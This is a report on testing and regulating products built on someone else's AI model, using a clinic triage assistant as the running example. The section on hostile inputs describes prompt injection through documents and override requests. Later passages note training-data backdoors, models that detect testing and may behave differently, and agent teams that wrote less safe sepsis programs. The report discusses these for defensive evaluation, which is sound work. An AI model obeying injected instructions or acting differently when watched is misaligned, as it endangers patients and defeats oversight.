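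The company could point out that the share of changes that undid earlier work fell slightly, and that developers did not have to fix AI-written changes unusually often. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and incidents. If a reworded instruction made the clinic assistant miss one more emergency in fifty, the error would probably never show up in these figures, because nobody would know there was anything to undo. An approval in the firm's records therefore proves little unless the records also show what the reviewer checked.

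### Banks and vendor models

American banks have used bought-in models for decades, for example to decide who gets a loan. From 2011 their supervisors, in guidance known as SR 11-7, told them to validate a vendor's model much as they would their own. Because a vendor might keep its code secret, the supervisors suggested other methods, such as varying the inputs to see how the output changed or comparing the model with another one. They also told banks to obtain the vendor's test results, check the model against the banks' own outcomes and plan for when the vendor stopped supporting it.

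The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. Under the new, shorter text, a vendor's trade secrets still do not excuse a bank from validating the model. Sound practice includes understanding how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, monitoring the model against real outcomes, and documenting and justifying any customisation. Validation normally comes before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

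The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. A small firm could not afford a validation department, but it could ask a doctor with no stake in the release date to examine the assistant and give that doctor the power to delay its release.

The guidance is a weak legal benchmark. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. More importantly, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The most developed American rules on buying someone else's model therefore do not cover the models that integrators now buy. The consultancy KPMG reports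 that the agencies plan to ask for information about such models.

The footnote leaves banks responsible for choosing suitable controls for whatever the guidance does not cover, so it reads more like a postponement than a finding that a buyer has nothing to check. An integrator's lawyer could still argue from it that even bank regulators did not think these principles suited foundation models.

### Medical devices and software of unknown provenance

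IEC 62304 is an international standard for medical device software, published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, for ready-made software that was not developed for use in a medical device and for older software without adequate records of its development. The definition was written with software such as operating systems and databases in mind, but a general-purpose model also fits it, since its provider did not train it to be part of a medical device.

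The duties depend on how badly the software could hurt someone. Software is in Class A if it cannot cause injury, Class B if it could cause a minor injury, and Class C if it could cause serious injury or death. To choose the class, manufacturers assume that the software will fail, because nobody can reliably calculate the probability of a software fault. They may consider safeguards outside the software. If the clinic assistant counted as a medical device, it would probably be in Class C, unless a safeguard such as a nurse reading every conversation reduced the danger.

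For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must write down what it needs the bought-in component to do and how well, and what other equipment the component needs to work. If the supplier publishes a list of known faults, the manufacturer must check it for any that could endanger a patient. It must also record the component's exact version and have a procedure for handling upgrades.

The first of these duties would change the clinic firm's work the most, because the firm would have to decide, before choosing a model, which symptoms the model must recognise and how often it may miss them. Few of the teams in the interview studies had written down anything like this. The check for known faults would be less useful, because model providers describe general weaknesses, such as a tendency to invent facts, and cannot list every question their model gets wrong.

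The standard is voluntary, but regulators in the United States and Europe accept it as evidence of sound development, so manufacturers have good reason to follow it. It could help a court even where the product is not a medical device, because device makers have accepted responsibility for software they did not write for almost 20 years, which suggests that others can too.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

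Article 13(5) of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes the same idea a binding security duty. A manufacturer that puts someone else's component into a digital product must exercise due diligence so that the component does not compromise the product's cybersecurity. The duty extends to free open-source components. It applies from 11 December 2027, and a breach can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's new reporting obligations took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

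The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give examples of due diligence. A manufacturer can check whether the component gets regular security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities, run extra tests, or look for the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Integrated Components and Dependencies*, a guide by the compliance company Sorena, distinguishes components inside the product from outside systems the product depends on. In a related summary of the Commission's answers, Sorena explains that a component does not need a CE mark and that how thoroughly to test it depends on its role and risk.

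Whether the due-diligence duty in Article 13(5) applies to a model could depend on whether the model is a component or an outside system. An integrator that downloads an open model and ships it inside a phone app has plainly added a component. A rented model that stays on the provider's servers would probably be an outside system. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed it or took responsibility for its design, and an integrator has done neither for a general-purpose model. As the product's manufacturer, the integrator would have to consider the rented model in the product's cybersecurity risk assessment and guard against its risks within the product, but the due-diligence duty would not apply to the model directly.

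The Act might not cover the clinic assistant. It exempts products covered by EU medical device law, which has its own security rules, and it generally excludes services that people use only through a website. Even if the Act did apply, the duty concerns security, so it could require a firm to ask whether a malicious document might take control of its assistant, but not whether the assistant gives sound advice about chest pain.

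### Rite Aid and DoNotPay

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has twice acted against companies it accused of not testing such technology. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from outside suppliers in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The system compared shoppers' faces with pictures of people the company suspected of theft and alerted staff when it found a match. In its December 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that employees had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid disputed the allegations.

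According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or ask whether anyone else had, even though one supplier had disclaimed any promise of accuracy in its contract. Rite Aid also did not measure false matches afterwards. A simple check would have exposed the problem, because over five days one person's picture set off more than 900 alerts in more than 130 stores across the country.

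The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the images it had collected, along with any algorithms built from them. Before using any similar biometric system, Rite Aid would have to test it in conditions close to those in its stores, and retest it at least once a year. It would also have to examine whether errors fell more heavily on people of a particular race, sex or age, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the order now matters mainly as an example for others to follow.

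DoNotPay, an integrator, sold subscriptions to a service it called a robot lawyer. According to the FTC's September 2024 complaint, the service combined the firm's own chatbot software with a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that employees had not tested the quality of most of the legal documents and advice the service produced, and that the firm had never hired a lawyer to do so. The final order, from early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. It also barred the firm from claiming without evidence that its service performed like a real lawyer.

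The two orders rest on different legal grounds. The FTC called DoNotPay's advertising deceptive, so the firm could comply by testing its service or by dropping the claim. The FTC accused Rite Aid of an unfair practice, meaning one that causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. That test resembles the weighing of cost against risk in negligence, and it doesn't depend on what the company promised. The Rite Aid order is therefore the more useful example for a patient harmed by the clinic assistant.

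Each order binds only the company it names, and the FTC can reverse its position. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation. A claimant could still use the Rite Aid complaint to show that by 2023 a regulator regarded testing a supplier's system before use as a basic precaution.

### What carries over to a model reached online

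An integrator that rents a model can send it questions and read the answers, but usually cannot inspect the model or its training data, and may not control when the model changes. These limits affect some existing rules more than others.

| Rule | What the buyer must do | Force in December 2026 | Fit with a model reached online |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance (2026) | Validate the vendor's model and monitor it against real outcomes | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI | Good for testing and monitoring, poor for studying design and data |
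| IEC 62304 | Specify what the component must do, record its version, check known faults | Voluntary, but regulators accept it | Good for the specification, partial for versions and faults |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(5) | Take care that components do not weaken security | Binding from 11 December 2027 | Probably does not cover the model directly |
| Rite Aid order | Test before use and every year in realistic conditions; stop if risks are out of control | Binds only Rite Aid | Good, because it needs no access to the model's inner workings |
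| DoNotPay order | Have evidence for claims about performance | Binds only DoNotPay | Good, for the same reason |

The duties that carry over best concern the model's behaviour. The clinic firm can write down what the assistant must do, test the assistant on realistic cases, compare its ratings with what later happened to patients, and advertise only what the evidence supports. None of this requires the model provider's cooperation. Bank supervisors accepted long ago that a buyer can learn much about a secret model from its inputs and outputs.

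Keeping track of versions is harder. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) is mainly about the risk that a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name or address. It cites research by Chen and colleagues on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in which the share of generated code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. It also cites Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4.

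Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial with 25 prompts. In one case, database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. Because the same model often answers the same question differently, one failure is only weak evidence of a hidden change. The researchers also used the public chat website, which shows no fixed version number. Providers often let paying developers choose a dated version of a model, so developers can keep at least part of the record that IEC 62304 requires. But the provider can still change the surrounding software or retire the version.

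Chishti and colleagues recommend logging the model's name and the time of every test, repeating the tests when the model changes, and refusing any update that fails them. A firm can refuse an update only while the old version is still available. If the provider changes the model in place, the firm may discover the problem after patients have begun using the new version. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to plan for losing a vendor's model, and the clinic firm needs a similar plan, such as sending every conversation to a nurse until the assistant passes its tests again.

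## How to test a model built by someone else

The clinic firm cannot inspect the model it rents, but it can test the product that patients will use. There is no standard procedure for this yet. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments from the American standards agency NIST, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". One of the more practical guides is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary document from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. It draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real products. Its outline suits the clinic assistant, but a firm whose mistakes can kill people needs more statistics than the guide supplies.

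### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The firm first writes down what the assistant is for. IMDA's worked example is a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and suggests how urgently they need care. IMDA treats wrong advice and bias, such as recommending a lower level of care to some groups, as serious risks. It is less concerned about data leaks and hostile messages because only staff use that chatbot. The clinic assistant does a similar job but takes messages from the public, so its firm also has to test for data leaks and hostile messages.

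The statement might say that the assistant advises adult patients in English and never changes a prescription. People will also use it in other ways. A parent will describe a baby's fever, someone will write in Spanish, and a stroke patient will type a question instead of calling an ambulance. The firm should decide what the assistant must do in each case and test that it does so. IMDA suggests that a product decline questions outside its field, which works for a shop's chatbot. But a flat refusal could be fatal if the parent has just written that the baby is struggling to breathe, so the clinic's assistant may need to respond to an out-of-scope question with an emergency number.

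### The acceptance threshold

An acceptance threshold is the failure rate above which a firm will not release a system. IMDA wants firms to set it before testing so that nobody changes it to suit the results. A firm may revise it later only with documented evidence, and may need to make it stricter if the failures turn out worse than expected.

The firm needs one limit for missed emergencies at the clinic and another for false alarms. Overall accuracy is a bad choice of threshold because, if one conversation in a hundred concerns an emergency, an assistant that called every conversation routine would be 99% accurate and miss every emergency. The limit on false alarms is needed because an assistant that sent everybody to hospital would never miss an emergency.

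Some failures need a limit of zero, which IMDA calls a hard gate. The clinic's doctors could list textbook emergencies, such as crushing chest pain with a numb arm, and block the release if the assistant gets any of them wrong. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but any failure on a high-stakes question requires investigation, whatever the total score.

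For the other emergencies, the obvious comparison is with the people who do the job now. Suppose the firm decides that the assistant may miss at most 1% of these emergencies. With about 2,000 a year, it could miss up to 20 patients annually. If the clinic's nurses miss half as many, the firm will struggle to defend its limit, and under the Hand formula it would also have to ask what a lower limit would cost.

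### The provider's documentation

Model providers publish test results and known weaknesses, and the AI Act requires them to give integrators certain technical information. The firm should check which languages and uses the provider tested, which uses it advises against, and its policy on changing and retiring versions. If the provider reports weaker results in Spanish, the firm knows to add Spanish test cases.

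Published scores deserve some suspicion. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends recording exactly what each benchmark measures and reading its questions where possible. A benchmark may be so easy that all good models score alike, or a model may score well because its training data contained the questions. Even an accurate score describes the model under the provider's settings, without the clinic's instructions, documents or patients. IMDA warns that fine-tuning can erode a model's safeguards, so the provider's safety results are even weaker evidence if the firm fine-tunes the model.

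### Test cases from the real setting

The best source of test cases is the messages patients have sent to the clinic, with names and other identifying details removed. Doctors then label each message with the response it needed. Real messages have spelling mistakes, leave out important facts and mention the worst symptom last. IMDA advises against testing a conversational product with multiple-choice questions, and the triage studies show how much the format can change the error rate.

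Old messages will contain few examples of rare emergencies, so doctors have to write more. A model can produce variations of these messages, provided a doctor checks that each one still describes an emergency. Some test cases should run over several turns. For example, a patient might mention heartburn, receive reassurance, and only then add that the pain has spread to the jaw.

The firm should also keep some test cases hidden from the developers, because only unseen cases can show whether a repair worked. Developers who see a failure will adjust the instructions until it disappears, and the assistant may then pass that case while still failing similar ones.

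### How many cases are enough

Suppose the assistant completes *n* test conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level of confidence:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At 200,000 conversations a year, that would mean 200 failures a year.

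Nearly all of those 200 could be missed emergencies. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain only about 30 emergencies, and even if the assistant caught all 30, it could still be missing almost one emergency in ten. The firm learns much more by testing emergencies separately. If it tests 300 and the assistant misses none, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1%, or 20 patients a year.

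However, good products can fail a test that allows no misses. An assistant that missed one emergency in 200 would have half the miss rate the firm allows, yet it would usually fail a test of this size. A larger test can allow a few misses and still show, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below 1%.

| Misses allowed | Emergency cases needed | Chance that an assistant with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes |
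|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The firm has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it runs 299 cases, sees one miss and then adds more cases until the numbers look acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

IMDA suggests 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of that size will expose a common fault but cannot show that a fault is rare. Even 200 emergency prompts without a miss would still be consistent with 30 misses a year. IMDA also estimates that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, which is too low. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 63%, and reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

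### Why related cases prove less

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the firm writes 60 patient stories and has a model reword each one 50 times. It now has 3,000 cases, but if the assistant responds correctly to one wording of a story, it will probably respond correctly to most of the others. If wording made no difference, the firm would have only 60 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 5% instead of 0.1%.

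The truth usually lies in between. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that a set of related cases is worth by dividing the total by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of versions of each story and *r* measures how strongly their results go together, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 50 versions and a modest *r* of 0.2, the divisor is 10.8. The 3,000 cases are then worth about 280, and the bound rises to about 1.1%.

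The same problem weakened the study of ChatGPT Health, whose 64 emergency responses came from just four written cases. Asking the assistant the same question 50 times is still useful for measuring how consistent its answers are, but it reveals little about how the assistant would respond to other patients. Money is better spent on writing new cases than on rewording old ones. Firms with a statistician can also use the methods in NIST's report AI 800-3 to estimate how hard each question is and how a model would do on similar questions outside the test. NIST tried these methods on 22 advanced models.

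### Correcting for an automated grader

Doctors are too expensive to read thousands of answers after every change, so firms often have another model grade them. The grader makes mistakes too. Its sensitivity is the share of bad answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for both, using a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. For failure rates, it becomes:

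true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and flags 3% of the assistant's answers. The true failure rate is 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 3,000 answers, about 34 are bad, and the grader flags 31 of them. It also flags 59 of the 2,966 good answers, so about two-thirds of its 90 flags are false alarms.

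A different grader could instead make the failure rate look too low. If it caught only 60% of bad answers and almost never flagged a good one, a true failure rate of 3% would look like 1.9%. This could happen when the grader and the assistant run on similar models, because both may fail to recognise the same emergency. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), graders remain inaccurate even after developers improve their instructions or train them to match human judgements.

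To use the formula, the firm has to measure the grader against human experts, and when failures are rare, small errors in that measurement can greatly change the result. If the grader's specificity were 99% instead of 98%, the same 3% of flags would imply a true failure rate of 2.2%, and if it were 97%, a rate of zero. If doctors had checked the grader on 500 good answers and 100 bad ones, Lee and colleagues' method for calculating the uncertainty would give a range for the true failure rate from zero to about 2.6%, which is too wide to show that the assistant meets a 1% threshold.

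The clinic firm can avoid most of this uncertainty by having doctors read all 90 flagged answers, which removes the false alarms. The doctors should also read a random sample of the answers the grader passed, to estimate how many bad ones it missed. They should read every answer in the hard-gate cases.

### Retrieval, tools and human reviewers

A patient is safe only if every part of the system works. Suppose there are 2,000 emergencies a year. The assistant recognises 98% of them, the alert reaches the nurse's screen 99% of the time, and the nurse responds in time to 95% of alerts. The system then handles about 92% of emergencies properly, leaving about 157 patients a year without the care they need in time. Testing the model alone would reveal only 40 of those failures.

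IMDA therefore distinguishes between output testing, which checks the finished product from the outside, and component testing, which checks its parts. An output test can miss a fault when the answer happens to be good. For example, the assistant might give correct advice about chest pain from the model's general knowledge even though its document search returned a page about parking. That answer would pass an output test, but the assistant could fail when a patient asked about a rule specific to the clinic.

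The firm can test a part in isolation or switch it off and see what changes. For the clinic, it could:

- leave an outdated chest-pain rule in the document store and check which version the assistant follows;
- cut the connection to patients' records and check whether the assistant admits that it cannot see them;
- send an urgent case at three in the morning and time the alert.

The firm should also test the human reviewers. With the clinic's agreement, it can add invented emergencies to the nurses' normal queue and count how many the nurses catch at the end of a busy shift. IMDA notes that people who check a large volume of output get tired and start trusting the machine. If the nurses catch nearly all the emergencies when they know about the test but far fewer when they don't, the firm should use the lower figure.

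### Teams of agents

Some products now divide work among several agents, and firms also use teams of agents to write their software. Testing one agent may reveal little about the team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same model. In one task, which is close to the clinic's work, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

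Each team of agents had eight coders and a manager that split the job into eight parts. The researchers gave the agents 400 patient records to learn from and tested the finished program on another 100. They instructed the agents to write a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases costs more than $1,400 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

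On this task, teams running on a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single Mythos agent's programs did. The drop was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for two less capable ones. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos had the smallest drop of the five models, at 3 points. An integrator therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from its model's general ability or from the team's results on another task.

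Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. In the most reliable design, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it.

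| Sepsis task, all five models | Extra share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Safety specification alone | 15 points |
| Single agent | 24 points |
| Safety lead alone | 26 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 points |

The likely reason is that agents in ordinary teams kept to their own part of the job. They tested the finished program less often, so they found fewer dangerous results, and they were less likely to fix those they did find. On the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker for the news recommender.

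A higher score shows more caution but not necessarily better judgement, because a program that treated every patient would catch every sepsis case and needlessly treat everyone else. The study also covered only Anthropic's models. Even so, a firm that uses agent teams has good reason to test the complete team and to make one agent or person responsible for its overall safety. It should not count mutual review as a safeguard until its own tests show that the review works.

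### Hostile inputs

Some people will try to make the assistant misbehave, either by typing a request to ignore its instructions or by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the assistant reads. For example, a patient could upload a referral letter containing an invisible instruction to rate that patient as urgent. The firm should plant such instructions in every kind of document and web page that the assistant can open, then ask ordinary questions that cause it to read them.

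Public collections of attacks are an easy place to start. Advai, a British testing company, used about 400 of them on CheckMate, a Singaporean fact-checking service that runs on WhatsApp. It then wrote 386 more to match how scams and false stories circulate there. IMDA reports that these tailored attacks were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service. For the clinic, doctors and receptionists would know things a security expert would not, such as which excuses people already use to get a relative's test results.

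Users can pressure an assistant without malice. A frightened patient may insist six times that the pain is only indigestion, and the assistant may eventually agree. IMDA suggests counting how many turns a product takes to give an unsafe answer.

The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to attacks because it is valid only when test cases resemble future cases. An attacker looks for a message that works and then repeats it, so withstanding 1,000 known attacks is weak evidence that the assistant will withstand a new one. The firm gets more protection by limiting what a successful attack could do. For example, if the assistant can open only the record of the patient who has logged in, no message can make it reveal another patient's.

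### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version of the model tested, with the instructions and documents used in the test. A new version can perform very differently. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76% on the same questions. The study also found the sharp fall in GPT-4's usable code.

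GPT-4 had mostly changed in how it responded to the prompt, which told it to work step by step. In March it did so, with answers averaging 638 characters, but in June it usually gave only a yes or no. In June it also called nearly every number composite, which was right about half the time because half the numbers were prime. The step-by-step instruction had raised accuracy by 24 points in March, but it made almost no difference in June. The clinic firm faces the same danger if its assistant is safe only because of an instruction to ask about symptoms before giving advice, since a new version of the model might not follow that instruction.

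The first defence is version pinning, which means using a dated version of the model. Chen and colleagues could make their comparison because OpenAI still offered both dated versions. But providers may still change their chips or software, compress the model to save money, or add new safety instructions without changing the version's name.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and some providers will return the highest of these on request. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour and tested whether the average probabilities had shifted. They monitored 189 endpoints, the online addresses where providers serve models, for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they detected 0.8 to 2.2 likely changes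 per endpoint per year. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 or more for the two older methods they tried.

The alarm cannot show whether a change matters to patients, since a new chip could set it off as easily as a new model. When it goes off, the firm should rerun its clinical tests. The alarm also works only where the provider returns probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models.

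Researchers have developed other methods to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model:

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers models whose weights are public, so that an auditor can compare the service with a genuine copy.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give, which can expose a provider that diverts only some of its traffic. This is difficult because honest providers also adjust settings that affect the text.
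- *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses to use, since small changes in the prompt rarely affect that choice. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models on which its developers evaluated it.

A small firm does not need to run audits like these. It can save its assistant's answers to a fixed set of cases, then rerun the cases every day and compare the new answers with the saved ones. Some answers will vary even if the model hasn't changed.

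Providers eventually retire old versions, so pinning only postpones the problem. Before the old version disappears, the firm should run the full test on its replacement and compare the results case by case. If each version misses five of the same 500 emergencies, the totals match, but the new version may miss five that the old one handled correctly. The firm also needs to repeat the full test when it changes the instructions, the document search or a connected tool. For routine checks, IMDA accepts a smaller selection of cases.

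### Monitoring, records and withdrawal

Tests before release happen under controlled conditions, and real patients will do things nobody anticipated. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies. They found wide agreement that organisations should monitor AI systems after release, but few proven methods for doing it. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance.

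For each conversation, the firm should log the model version, the instructions, the documents the search returned, the answer and what the staff did next. Without those records, it cannot work out why a patient received bad advice. The firm also needs to tell the clinic how to report problems, because the clinic's staff will often hear about them first.

Random checks find rare errors very slowly. If the assistant misses 40 emergencies a year among the roughly 198,000 conversations it rates routine, about one in 5,000 of those conversations contains a missed emergency. A nurse who read 1,000 of them every month would find two or three a year. The firm can find more by reading the conversations that mention chest pain, breathlessness or suicide, and by asking the clinic which patients went to hospital within a few days of receiving routine advice.

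The firm should decide in advance what will make it withdraw the assistant. One failure on a hard-gate emergency could be enough. For other misses, a limit of 20 a year averages fewer than two a month. If the assistant were just within that limit, chance alone would produce six or more misses in fewer than one month in a hundred, so six known misses in a month would be a strong reason to withdraw it. The firm should investigate each miss without waiting for the count to reach six. For withdrawal to be practical, the clinic needs enough nurses to take over the conversations, and somebody on duty needs the authority to switch the assistant off.

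### What an integrator cannot find

The firm cannot practically test for very rare failures. To show that the assistant fails in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, which is more conversations than it handles in a year. A failure rate of one in 100,000 might mean only two failures a year, but either could be fatal.

Some defects from training may stay hidden however many ordinary tests the firm runs. Someone who tampered with the training data could teach a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase. IMDA warns that models, instructions and document collections from unverified sources can contain such backdoors. If the phrase does not appear in the firm's test cases, 3,000 clean trials are no evidence against a backdoor, since a failure-rate bound covers only the kind of input that the firm tried. The firm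 can reduce the risk by choosing suppliers carefully and limiting the assistant's permissions, but finding the backdoor would probably require access to the model and its training data, which the firm does not have.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested. Rao and colleagues note that this raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. A test is easy to spot if every message is tidy, every patient has a serious illness and every conversation stays on topic. The firm can make its test cases look more like real traffic and send them through the same system that patients use.

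A silent trial is better still. For a month, the assistant drafts answers to real messages while nurses handle them as usual, and patients never see the drafts. Doctors then compare the drafts with what the nurses did. At the clinic's usual volume, a month would provide about 16,700 conversations, including 167 emergencies. Even if the assistant missed none of the emergencies, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.8%, so the firm would still need the larger emergency test. But if the assistant did well in the artificial test and badly in the silent trial, the firm would know not to trust the first result.

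### Low and high stakes

Most products do not need all of this. Suppose the same firm builds a tool that drafts the clinic's newsletter, which a staff member edits before sending. A mistake would usually be embarrassing at worst, and somebody would probably notice it. IMDA still recommends simple tests where the risks are small, and these would take a few days.

| | Minimum for the newsletter tool | What the clinic assistant needs |
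|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One page on intended use and likely misuse | The same, plus a required response to each misuse, approved by doctors |
| Threshold | A pass mark fixed in advance | Separate limits for missed emergencies and false alarms, and hard gates |
| Provider's documentation | Read the limits on use and the retirement policy | Also check what the published scores measure |
| Test cases | 30 to 50 for a narrow topic, 100 to 200 for a wider one | At least 299 independent emergencies with no misses, or more if the firm allows some |
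| Grading | Automated, with human spot checks | Doctors read every flagged answer and a sample of the rest |
| Whole system | Try the finished product | Also test the document search, alerts and nurses, then run a silent trial |
| Hostile inputs | A small public set of attacks | Attacks written for the clinic, through every route into the system |
| Model changes | Pin the version and rerun a selection of cases | Pin the version, check it daily and run the full test before any switch |
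| After release | Keep logs, take complaints and have an off switch | Also track what happened to patients, and have a written stopping rule and nurses ready to take over |

A product can move from one column to the other even if its code doesn't change. If the clinic began using the newsletter tool to write advice on medicine doses, the firm would have to test the tool again after learning of the new use.

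A small company can afford the full programme. Writing and checking 800 emergency cases would cost $40,000 if doctors spent 20 minutes on each at $150 an hour. The company could reuse most of the cases to test later versions, but it would have to replace any that its developers had seen. A company that could not afford this could sell a narrower product, such as an assistant that books appointments and sends every message about symptoms to a nurse.

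## How the EU AI Act divides duties

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will legally require much of the testing that a careful integrator now does voluntarily. The requirement covers only high-risk systems, and it applies to products sold in the EU wherever the seller is based. If the clinics in the example are in the EU, the Act divides responsibility for the assistant among the company that trained the model, the software firm and the clinic chain. The largest share can move from one to another if the product changes.

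### Providers and deployers

The Act treats a model and a system as different things. A foundation model, which the Act calls a general-purpose AI model, is only a component. It becomes part of an AI system when somebody adds whatever else people need in order to use it, such as a screen to type into. The main roles are:

- **Provider:** a person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name or trademark, for payment or free.
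- **Downstream provider:** the provider of an AI system that has a model inside it, whether its own or another company's.
- **Deployer:** a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

The software firm is therefore a downstream provider and the clinic chain is a deployer. A chain that hired contractors to build an assistant and released it under its own name would instead be the provider, even if its staff had written no code. An employed engineer has no duties of their own under these definitions, but a freelancer who sold an assistant under their own name would have all of a provider's duties.

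### What makes the clinic assistant high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. According to *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the list also covers systems that triage emergency healthcare patients. The software firm would have difficulty arguing that a clinic's message queue is not emergency care, because its product is meant to identify heart attacks, among other things.

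An AI system is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU product safety law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's coordination group for medical devices, puts class IIa, IIb and III devices in this category, but not ordinary class I devices. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or above, so the assistant is probably high-risk on this ground too.

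The firm cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having a nurse check the results. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human review does not change what a system is for. Making the urgency flag a separate module would not help either, since one high-risk module can make the whole system high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke.

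Narrowing the product would work better. Annex III has an exception for systems that perform a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of recruitment software, where a tool that scores applicants is high-risk but one that only schedules their interviews is exempt. By the same reasoning, an assistant that only booked appointments would probably be exempt. The firm makes this judgement itself, but an authority can overrule it.

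### What the model provider owes the integrator

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give integrators enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission expects providers to offer this documentation without waiting for a request, and to keep it current. Annex XII sets the minimum contents:

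- the tasks the model is meant for, the systems it suits, and its licence and acceptable use policy;
- its release date, distribution methods, architecture and number of parameters;
- the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs;
- the instructions, tools and infrastructure needed to build it into a product;
- the type and origin of the data used to train and test it, and how the provider selected that data.

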